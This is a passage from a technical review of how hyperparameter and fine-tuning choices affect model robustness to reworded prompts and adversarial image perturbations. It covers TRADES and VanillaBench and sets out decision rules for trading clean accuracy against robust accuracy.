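Even if dropout creates copies, they may not protect against rewording. Liu and colleagues expected dropout to make a model retrieve facts less consistently. If two phrasings draw on different copies, one copy can't make up for a fault in the other, and the model may give different answers. The main experiments didn't compare the models on altered prompts, so they can't show whether removing dropout makes a model more or less fragile.

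### Weights on the prompt and the response

In instruction tuning, each training example has a prompt and a response, and the usual loss counts only the response tokens. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the prompt tokens a weight λₚ and the response tokens a weight λᵣ:

loss = −(λₚ · Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ · Σ log p(response tokens)) / N,

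where N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual loss has λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. They tried weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in every combination except two zeros. With five models of one to eight billion parameters and three datasets, this produced 525 fine-tuned models.

They scored each model on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation. The usual weights did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat the usual ones by 6.55% on average, but by less than 5% in nine of the 15 combinations. Part of this gain is probably luck, because they picked the best of 35 settings using the same scores they reported.

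When λₚ is 0, lowering the response weight λᵣ multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which leaves its minimum in the same place. Any benefit must then come from changes to the training process, such as smaller steps or relatively stronger weight decay. Lowering λᵣ is therefore partly an indirect way to change ordinary hyperparameters.

Chatterjee and colleagues measured robustness with the Prompt Sensitivity Index (POSIX), which they had introduced in 2024. The index measures how much the log-likelihood of a response changes when the prompt is replaced with one that has the same intent but different spelling, wording or format, so a lower value means less sensitivity. They calculated it from variants of 5,000 prompts.

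The weights that gave the best scores only partly matched those that made models least sensitive. Full weight on the response was rarely best for either score or sensitivity, and the usual weights gave the lowest sensitivity in just one of the 15 combinations. With those weights, Llama-3-8B became more sensitive than before fine-tuning on all three datasets. Sensitivity kept falling as the response weight fell, but the best-scoring response weight averaged between 0.43 and 0.64, depending on the benchmark. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate response weight as a compromise, but they don't count how often the same pair of weights was best on both measures.

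Tuning these weights for task scores would therefore probably give a less sensitive model than the usual loss would, though not the least sensitive one. As with other sensitivity scores, a low value doesn't mean the answers are correct, and a model that fine-tuning has barely changed could also score low. The test prompts also came from one of the three fine-tuning datasets, so a third of the models may have trained on some of these prompts.

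### Fine-tuning code models on perturbed prompts

Developers can also alter the training prompts. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned models that write programs from descriptions. They trained the models on about 30,000 programming instructions, either unchanged or with nine kinds of changes, including typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back.

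They tested the models on 161 Python problems with clean and altered descriptions. The score, Pass@1, is the percentage of generated programs that pass the problem's tests. Each cell in the table gives the score for ordinary fine-tuning first, then the score for fine-tuning on perturbed data.

| Model | Pass@1, clean | Pass@1, altered | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 → 20.2 | 17.9 → 17.7 | 16.0 → 12.4 |
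| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 → 24.3 | 23.6 → 23.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 → 14.2 | 14.3 → 14.7 | −3.6 → −3.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 29.3 | 28.3 → 11.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 37.9 → 37.5 | 31.3 → 33.0 | 17.4 → 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 42.4 | 12.2 → 15.2 |
| Average | 30.9 → 29.9 | 26.3 → 26.8 | 12.8 → 8.2 |

Fine-tuning on perturbed data raised Pass@1 on altered prompts by only about half a point, equivalent to less than one problem in 161, and lowered the clean score by one point. Average relative degradation fell by over a third, which suggests a larger gain in robustness than the scores on altered prompts show. Estimating those scores from the average clean scores and average degradation gives a rise from 26.9% to 27.4%. The measured values are slightly lower, because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages, but the gain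 is about the same.

Even that gain depends on one model, the full-precision CodeLlama-7B. Without it, the average on altered prompts is 26.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.3% after fine-tuning on perturbed data. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, got worse on both kinds of prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained CodeLlama-7B at 50 times the learning rate of the other models and for five epochs instead of two. They didn't vary these settings within a model, so it is unclear whether the settings contributed to its larger gain.

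Most of the gain in robustness came from ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the models averaged 26.1% on clean prompts but only 6.2% on altered ones. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the average on altered prompts to 26.3%.

Training on perturbed data did help against some changes. When the test prompts contained typing errors and changes of case, StarCoderBase-1B scored 16.6% after training on all nine kinds of change, compared with 14.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only on word-level changes lowered Pass@1 on prompts with such changes from 18.4% to 16.5%. The model's relative degradation on these prompts still improved, from 13.6% to 3.5%, but only because its score on clean prompts fell even further, from 21.3% to 17.1%.

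The share of perturbed examples in the training data is itself a hyperparameter. Liu and colleagues tried seven values from 0% to 100% and found the best balance between clean scores and relative degradation at 50–70%, although robustness didn't rise steadily with the share. On average, tuning for clean Pass@1 would favour ordinary data over fully perturbed data. Some of the altered problems may have had a different correct answer. For example, one original task was to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold, but the altered description can be read as a request to check whether every pair is.

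### Training on several wordings

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of training a model on several templates (different wordings of the same task). They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new types of task. The main score was Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

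The simplest methods differed only in how they grouped training examples. They mixed all templates at random, put every template for an example in the same batch, or used one template per batch. Two other methods, PPCL and CoIN, were more complex and added a term to the loss. PPCL penalises differences between the model's output probabilities for two wordings, and CoIN makes the internal representations of equivalent prompts more alike.

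Training on several templates helped the small models most. Switching from a single template per dataset to one template per batch raised Llama3.2-1B's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. For Llama3.1-8B, most of the methods lowered the worst-template score. Across all methods, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance.

The next table shows what happens if a developer picks the method with the best average score over all templates.

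| Model | Method with the best average | Its worst-template score | Highest worst-template score of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | one template per batch | 0.449 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3-8B | CoIN | 0.480 | 0.485 |
| Llama3.2-1B | one template per batch | 0.363 | 0.379 |
| Llama3.1-8B | PPCL | 0.470 | 0.530 |

For three of the models, choosing the method with the highest average score also gives a worst-template score close to the best available. For Llama3.1-8B, however, choosing CoIN over PPCL would have lowered the average by only 0.006 and raised the worst-template score by 0.060. This average already covers many wordings, so it is a better guide to robustness than the single-format score developers usually tune for.

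Testing consistency only on the training tasks can also be misleading. On held-out examples of those tasks, Llama3.2-1B's output probabilities differed much less between templates after PPCL than after single-template training, with a divergence of 0.024 against 0.109. On the new tasks, divergence was higher after PPCL, at 0.088 against 0.070. Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that the added loss terms work as intended in training but don't generalise.

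On Qwen3-0.6B, raising the weight of PPCL's consistency penalty from 1 to 10 lowered the average score from 0.509 to 0.495 and raised the worst-template score from 0.359 to 0.367. A weight of 100 reduced both drastically. The small gain at 10 may be noise, so this is little evidence that a stronger penalty would be worth the lower average score.

### Limiting the size of LoRA updates

Large LoRA updates could amplify the effect of a changed prompt on the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the text influences the output. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore penalised the size of the LoRA matrices, much as weight decay would. They added a second penalty on the parts of a summary whose meaning changes most when the prompt does, and compared the combined method with R3F and SMART, two earlier methods for robust fine-tuning.

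For BART-base, a small model that summarised news articles, the paper reports an average loss of 0.12% of the clean Rouge-L score after the prompts changed, 81% less than with SMART. But the losses it lists for the three kinds of change average 0.26%, which makes the reduction about 60%. SMART lost only 0.64%, so there was little left to improve. SMART did slightly better on a separate measure of how much the summary's meaning changed.

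Results for the larger Mistral-7B on biomedical articles were also mixed. The new method lost 7.5% of its Rouge-L score, against 12.4% for SMART, but the meaning of its summaries changed more. The two methods tied on a combined measure of robustness, so the new method's much smaller LoRA updates (58 on a measure of size, against 462 for SMART) didn't make the model more robust overall. The main comparison doesn't include clean scores or a model trained with ordinary LoRA, so it can't show whether tuning for clean summaries would have chosen a weaker penalty.

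### Ordinary hyperparameters remain untested

No study found so far has varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay or LoRA rank of a language model and reported its robustness to altered prompts at each value. *PLoRA* varied three of these four settings but measured accuracy rather than robustness. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried six learning rates for each model and type of loss but reported robustness only at the rate they selected. Chatterjee and colleagues came closest. They measured both task scores and prompt sensitivity across a full grid of loss weights, but kept the learning rate and batch size fixed for each model. It is therefore still unclear whether tuning these settings for held-out loss or task scores makes language models less robust to rewording.

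## The accuracy cost of adversarial training

In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, adversarial training gave far better protection than the best ordinary hyperparameters they found. But it usually lowers clean accuracy, so a search that ranks settings by clean accuracy will tend to turn adversarial training off.

### The training loop

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Adversarial training first perturbs the examples to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. For images with an L∞ budget, each step runs as follows.

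1. Take a batch of training images and add a tiny random change to each.
2. Run a gradient attack on the images, often with about ten small steps, keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

Adversarial training computes the attack on each new batch against the updated network, so the attack adapts as the network improves. Every attack step needs its own gradient, which typically makes training more than ten times slower. A linear classifier doesn't need this iterative search, because the dual norm gives the worst-case change exactly.

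Two settings control how strongly the attack influences training. The training budget ε limits how much the attack can change each image. The weight on robustness determines how much the altered images count relative to the clean ones, either through their share of each batch or through a multiplier in the loss. If either setting is zero, the result is ordinary training.

### Natural error and boundary error

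TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has an explicit weight on robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an allowed perturbation can make the model get wrong. Some of these inputs are wrong even without a perturbation, which is the natural error. The model gets the others right, but they lie within ε of its decision boundary, which is the boundary error. So

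robust error = natural error + boundary error.

If a model misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images and an attacker can change its answer on 25 of the other 90, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 25% and the robust error is 35%.

Training can't minimise these counts directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change them. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each count with a smooth loss. Their argument assumes two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1 and a score f(x).

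1. The model is wrong when y·f(x) is zero or negative. Replace this count with φ(y·f(x)), where φ is never negative, is at least 1 for a wrong answer, and falls as the signed score rises.
2. An input is near the boundary when some allowed x′ has a score of the opposite sign, so that f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative. Replace this count with the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) within the budget, where λ is a positive constant.
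3. Neither replacement is ever smaller than the count it replaces, so their sum is an upper limit on the robust error.

For more than two classes, TRADES uses an ordinary classification loss L and moves the constant outside it, as β = 1/λ. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack. It doesn't use labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images too.

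### Why tuning for clean accuracy removes the protection

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Ordinary training gave 95.3% clean accuracy. TRADES gave 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with β = 6. Clean accuracy also fell and robust accuracy rose when they increased β in finer steps on the smaller ResNet-18. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because attacks and training methods have both improved since 2019.

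| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Tuning for clean accuracy would select 0.1, the smallest value on the list, and would probably have selected zero if that had been an option. Increasing the value from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

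A larger training budget can make the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness even worse. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of the ReBAT method on CIFAR-10. Raising the training budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. With 10,000 test images, a gain that small could easily be noise.

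Clean accuracy sometimes falls only slightly, or not at all. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered TRADES's clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the most harmful of ten rotated and shifted versions of each CIFAR-10 image. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. A hyperparameter search based on clean accuracy could have chosen robust training here, although the gap is too small to rely on.

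### VanillaBench and the choice of reference

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy but not the clean accuracy an ordinary model would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference between the two for all 186 robust models on four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The models date from 2018 to 2024.

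Bunzel matched each model by hand to an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture, using published accuracies. He also compared it with the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard. The table shows the average results, with losses in clean accuracy given in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost, same or similar architecture | Cost, same architecture only | Cost, best ordinary model |
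|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Only 90 models had exact matches. For another 94, nobody had published the architecture's accuracy under ordinary training, so Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. If the larger network would do better with ordinary training, this proxy understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. One robust WideResNet-70-16 appears to beat ordinary training by 0.17 points.

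On CIFAR-100, the use of proxies seems to have inflated the estimated accuracy loss. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. At least one comparison therefore appears to use a figure from the wrong dataset, and the average loss of 17.5 points is probably too high. The 14.0-point figure is safer, although it comes from only ten models.

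The accuracy loss depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The most robust ImageNet model has 78.8% clean accuracy, which is 12.2 points below the best ordinary model but only 3.8 below the median one. The gap to the best ordinary model is the accuracy a user gives up by insisting on robustness, including the part that comes from a better architecture. Someone who has already chosen an architecture needs a comparison with an ordinary model of the same architecture.

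Even an exact match doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust models on the first track used extra training data, which can raise clean accuracy and hide some of the loss from adversarial training. For ImageNet, Bunzel used reference models with their original training recipes, although better recipes exist.

The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust models on the first track average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the track's average. Better methods have therefore improved both clean and robust accuracy, even though changing β or ε within one method usually raises one and lowers the other.

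### How much of the cost comes from poor tuning

Some of the accuracy loss may come from badly chosen settings. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the maximum perturbation size used in training and the share of altered images in each batch. They tested 50 combinations on each of two datasets, handwritten digits and SVHN house numbers, training each combination ten times. Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting rose. Robust accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to networks too small to learn from such strong attacks.

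They then searched for the best settings. On SVHN, the most robust combination they found had 40.0% robust and 70.9% clean accuracy, using a training budget of 0.049 and altering 48% of each batch. When they ruled out combinations that lost more than 14 points of clean accuracy, they found one with 38.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy, using a budget of 0.032 and altering 22% of each batch. Tuning for robust accuracy alone had therefore gained less than two points of robust accuracy and lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy.

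*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) examines whether a network trained first on clean images and then against attacks should use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size in both phases. The researchers tested 19,208 configurations across three networks and datasets, using about 50,000 hours of processor time. Separate settings for the two phases cut clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%.

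These are relative reductions, so cutting a 20% error by 80% leaves 4%. They are also the largest gains found when the first phase could use any settings, including poor ones that the second phase would inherit if settings were shared. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best separate settings with the best shared ones, the largest gain was about 30%, and the average gain was 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error. The two averages come from separate searches, one for each kind of error, so a single configuration might not achieve both.

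If a 9% reduction applied to the average CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench under L∞ attacks, its clean error would fall from 12.5% to 11.4%, recovering about 1.1 of the 7.6 points lost. This is only a rough estimate, because Mendes and colleagues used different networks, trained for 16 epochs and tried only two learning rates. Some of the gain may also be luck, since separate settings gave the search eight times as many configurations to choose from.

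The best configurations tended to use lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Training with fewer attack steps is sometimes enough to find them. Results from five or ten steps had a correlation above 80% with results from the full 20, but for single-step training the correlation fell as low as 53%.

Dropout is another setting that ordinary tuning can get wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, added it to several robust training methods. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. With TRADES on CIFAR-10 (β = 6), it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and hardly changed clean accuracy. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the same dropout rate changed clean accuracy by only 0.06 points, so someone tuning it before adding adversarial training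 would have had no reason to choose it. But with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy and very slightly lowered robust accuracy.

### The case for and against an inherent trade-off

Better tuning can't recover the accuracy lost to adversarial training if no classifier is both accurate and robust. For example, on a data distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier averages thousands of weak features that a small L∞ attack can reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes an informal theorem that accuracy and robustness conflict for some data distributions, though not necessarily for photographs.

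Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example, in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. However, the attack changes the correct label, which a perturbation in the usual sense does not do.

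Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes are too far apart for such examples to apply. They measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one from a different class. The last column of the table gives half the smallest of these distances.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
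| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet also contained a few such images.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still picks the correct class. For all four datasets, r is larger than the usual attack budget.

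This proves that a suitable classifier exists for separated classes, but not that training can find it. The proof constructs the classifier from every possible image in each class, while training uses only a sample. Separation is also easy to satisfy in the L∞ norm, because two images count as far apart if a single pixel value differs enough. Even randomly labelled photographs would usually satisfy it, although their labels would have no pattern to learn.

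### Too little data, or too hard to train

A robust classifier may exist but require far more data to learn than an accurate one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an extreme example. Each input has a long list of features equal to +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of the whole list. One extra feature reveals the label but is tiny, so a small perturbation can erase it.

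A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right on clean inputs. A robust classifier has to learn the correct label for each list separately. The 16 large features allow 65,536 possible lists, and the 1,024 training examples cover at most 1,024 of them. On the rest, a robust classifier does no better than chance, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%. Robust learning fails here even though the classes are far enough apart to meet the condition of Yang and colleagues, since any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one large feature.

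Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained, using patterns that a small perturbation could hide. They also trained networks that limit how far any change in the input can move the output. Doubling the training data raised these networks' provable robust accuracy by about five points, while more computation alone helped less. This result may not carry over exactly to adversarial training, which doesn't impose that limit but shows a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

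Limited data can also explain why adversarial training makes predictions on clean inputs worse. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding correct examples can increase the error of a linear regression. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the training data so far contain no information about either. The solution with the smallest weights sets both to 0. If we add an example in which both features equal 1 and the outcome is correctly recorded as 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is wrong. If the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough data would correct both weights and remove the problem.

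Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels extra images and a second network trains adversarially on both the original and extra images. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

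The remaining loss of accuracy could reflect a shortage of data, but a robust classifier may also take more computation to find. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a classifier that is both accurate and robust takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. According to a scaling study described by Prach and Lampert, matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take much more computation than training recent large language models. Prach and Lampert doubt that network size is currently the main obstacle, because their own networks could fit the training images robustly.

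Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and links it to the features a model learns. The evidence from images suggests that more data and better training can reduce the cost, and that it is not mathematically unavoidable. But no robust model in VanillaBench matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

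## Rules for trading a small metric loss for robustness

Robust models are usually somewhat less accurate on clean inputs, so whoever picks the hyperparameters has to decide how much accuracy to give up. There are several rules for making this decision, and they can select different settings from the same results. In an invented example, a team trains a classifier under five settings and scores each one on the same 1,000 validation examples, first unaltered and then attacked within a fixed budget.

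| Setting | Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 95% | 30% |
| B | 40 | 94.6% | 28% |
| C | 90 | 94% | 34% |
| D | 60 | 91% | 55% |
| E | 50 | 85% | 60% |

Every setting wins under some rule.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | A |
| One-standard-error rule | B |
| Highest robust accuracy with at least 93% clean accuracy | C |
| Highest average of clean and robust accuracy | D |
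| Weighted average with 70% of the weight on robust accuracy | E |

### The one-standard-error rule

1. Find the setting with the highest clean accuracy and the standard error of its score.
2. Subtract the standard error from that accuracy.
3. Among the settings that score at least this much, pick the simplest.

A's standard error is 0.7 points, so the cut-off is 94.3%. A and B pass it, and B wins because it uses fewer features.

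B is slightly less robust than A, so following the rule here lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness. Leo Breiman and his colleagues proposed the rule in 1984 for pruning decision trees, where the simplest setting is the one that gives the smallest tree. The rule doesn't account for perturbed inputs, and a simpler model may be more or less robust depending on the perturbation.

Changing the third step to pick the most robust setting instead of the simplest would select A, but the margin would still depend on the size of the validation set. With 100 examples the standard error is 2.2 points, so C would qualify and be selected. With 10,000 it is 0.2 points, and only A would qualify. The standard error is a poor guide to how much accuracy to give up, because the value of robustness to a user does not depend on how many validation examples the team collected.

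### A floor on clean accuracy

The team can instead set a minimum clean accuracy, discard every setting below it, and pick the most robust of the rest. They would choose C with a minimum of 93% and D with a minimum of 90%. D's clean accuracy is three points lower than C's, but its robust accuracy is 21 points higher.

This rule suits projects where a contract or a safety case already sets a minimum. Otherwise the floor is somewhat arbitrary, and a small change in it can have a large effect. Listing the best setting for several floors would show the team what it gives up by insisting on 93%. A team that chooses settings by worst-group accuracy can also use a floor, with the worst group's score replacing robust accuracy.

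### A weighted sum

A weighted sum gives each setting the score

(1 − w) · clean accuracy + w · robust accuracy,

where w is between 0 and 1, and picks the highest. A wins when w is below 0.14, D wins between 0.14 and 0.55, and E wins above that.

No weight selects C, although no other setting is better than C on both measures. C is a poor compromise between A and D, because answering a random quarter of inputs with D and the rest with A would match C's clean accuracy of 94% and give a robust accuracy of at least 36%, compared with C's 34%. A team that can deploy only one model might still want C, and would have to use a floor instead of a weight to find it.

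### The Pareto front

A setting is on the Pareto front if no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. To find the front, the team compares every pair of settings and removes any that another beats in this way. A beats B on both accuracies, so the team removes B and keeps A, C, D and E. The team still has to choose among these four, but it has no reason to choose B if only the two accuracies matter. If the team also values using few features, B returns to the front.

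Software can search for the Pareto front without training a model at every point of a grid. The *pared* package (Das, Robinson and Peterson, 2025) does this for several penalised models, including the elastic net, a linear model that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The package fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to pick the next settings to try. For the elastic net, the three goals are a good fit, few non-zero weights and a small L2 norm of the weights.

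Das and colleagues include the L2 norm because a smaller norm suggests a lower risk of overfitting, and robustness is not among these goals. But for a linear model this norm also measures exposure to L2 perturbations, so a user of the package can read the trade-off between fit and L2 robustness from its plot. They also cite earlier work that found many combinations of the two elastic-net penalties fit about equally well, so adding a second criterion may worsen the fit very little.

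### Comparing scores on the same examples

The rules above treat the scores as exact, but A and C differ by only one point of clean accuracy. Because the team scored both settings on the same examples, it should use the paired standard error, which it can calculate by counting the examples on which they disagree. If A alone is right on b examples and C alone on c, the standard error of the difference is

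√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 16, c = 6 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.47 points. The gap is just over two standard errors, which suggests that C really is less accurate.

Pairing also works for robust accuracy because the original images are the same, even though the attack alters each one differently for each model. If A and B were tested on separate samples, A's two-point lead would be one standard error. If they are tested on the same images and disagree on 60 attacked examples, with A right on 40 of them, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the lead is probably real.

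### The break-even rule

A weighted sum needs a weight, and the expected cost of errors can supply one. Let π be the share of inputs in use that are perturbed. Let an error on a clean input cost 1 and an error on a perturbed input cost k. A setting with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r then has an expected cost per input of

(1 − π)(1 − c) + πk(1 − r).

Suppose a more robust setting loses Δc of clean accuracy and gains Δr of robust accuracy. Switching to it adds (1 − π)Δc to the cost and removes πkΔr. It is the better choice when

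πkΔr > (1 − π)Δc, or equivalently π > Δc / (Δc + kΔr).

If errors on clean and perturbed inputs are equally harmful, a setting that lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises accuracy on perturbed inputs by 20 is worth choosing when more than 1/21 of inputs, or 4.8%, are perturbed. The CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy and had 53.4% robust accuracy under L∞ attacks. If an ordinary model would get every attacked image wrong, that trade is worthwhile when more than 7.6/(7.6 + 53.4) of inputs, or about 12.5%, are attacked. The threshold falls to 1.4% if an error under attack is ten times as harmful as one on a clean input.

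The next table applies the rule to the five settings. B and C are never the cheapest.

| Cost of an error on a perturbed input (k) | A is cheapest | D is cheapest | E is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π below 13.8% | 13.8% to 54.5% | above 54.5% |
| 5 | π below 3.1% | 3.1% to 19.4% | above 19.4% |
| 20 | π below 0.8% | 0.8% to 5.7% | above 5.7% |

The rule works only if r and π refer to the same kind of perturbation. If 10% of photographs are blurred, r should be the accuracy on blurred photographs. Using accuracy under a worst-case attack would exaggerate the harm from blur, and could lead the team to choose a setting that resists attacks but does no better on blurred photographs.

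Carlini and colleagues write that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely (small π) and errors under attack do little harm (small k). By the formula, with π at 0.1% and k at 1, a gain of 20 points of robust accuracy justifies a loss of only 0.02 points of clean accuracy, which is far too small to detect with 1,000 validation examples.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the same comparison for three ImageNet models, one undefended, one defended with M-PGD and one defended with ALP. It assumes that all errors are equally bad. ALP beat the undefended model once attacks made up about 7.1% of inputs. M-PGD had better clean accuracy than ALP but, like setting C, was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

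Goodfellow warned that a better attack could change this result. The robust accuracy of ALP, the logit-pairing defence, later fell from a claimed 27.9% to 0.6%. If the undefended model got every attacked image wrong, a break-even share of 7.1% implies that ALP lost about 2.1 points of clean accuracy. With the same loss but a gain in robust accuracy of 0.6 points instead of 27.9, the break-even share would have been about 78%. An error in measuring robustness can therefore matter more than any reasonable disagreement about π.

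### When an attacker chooses the share

For accidental perturbations, a deployer can estimate π by counting how many inputs in a real sample are blurred, incomplete or misspelt. Past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones, because attackers respond to the model. Goodfellow notes that the calculation assumes the same π for every model, although people may attack vulnerable models more often.

Which model is better can depend on whether the attack rate changes with the model deployed. If attacks make up 10% of inputs for either model, and k is 1, A has an expected error rate of 11.5% and D has 12.6%, so A is better. But if attackers target D less often because more of their attempts fail, and attacks drop to 2% of its inputs, D's expected error rate is 9.7% and D is better.

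An attacker who finds one input that fools a model can also send it repeatedly, as Goodfellow points out. The model's robust accuracy across many different images is then a poor guide to its error rate in use. An attack succeeds on 70% of images against A and 45% against D, so an attacker needs to try an average of 1.4 images to fool A and 2.2 to fool D, a difference of less than one image despite D's 25-point advantage.

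If the team can give only a range for π, it can compare how many errors the wrong choice would add at each end. Suppose π is between 2% and 30%, with k = 1. At 2%, choosing D instead of A adds 3.4 errors per 100 inputs, and at 30%, choosing A instead of D adds 4.7. A team that wants to limit its largest possible regret would choose D, but a team that thinks the low end is much more likely could reasonably choose A.

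### Testing settings against a reliability limit

A setting that meets a floor on the validation data may fall below it in use, because the validation score is noisy. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe learn-then-test, a method that limits the chance of this. For the error rate or any other loss between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

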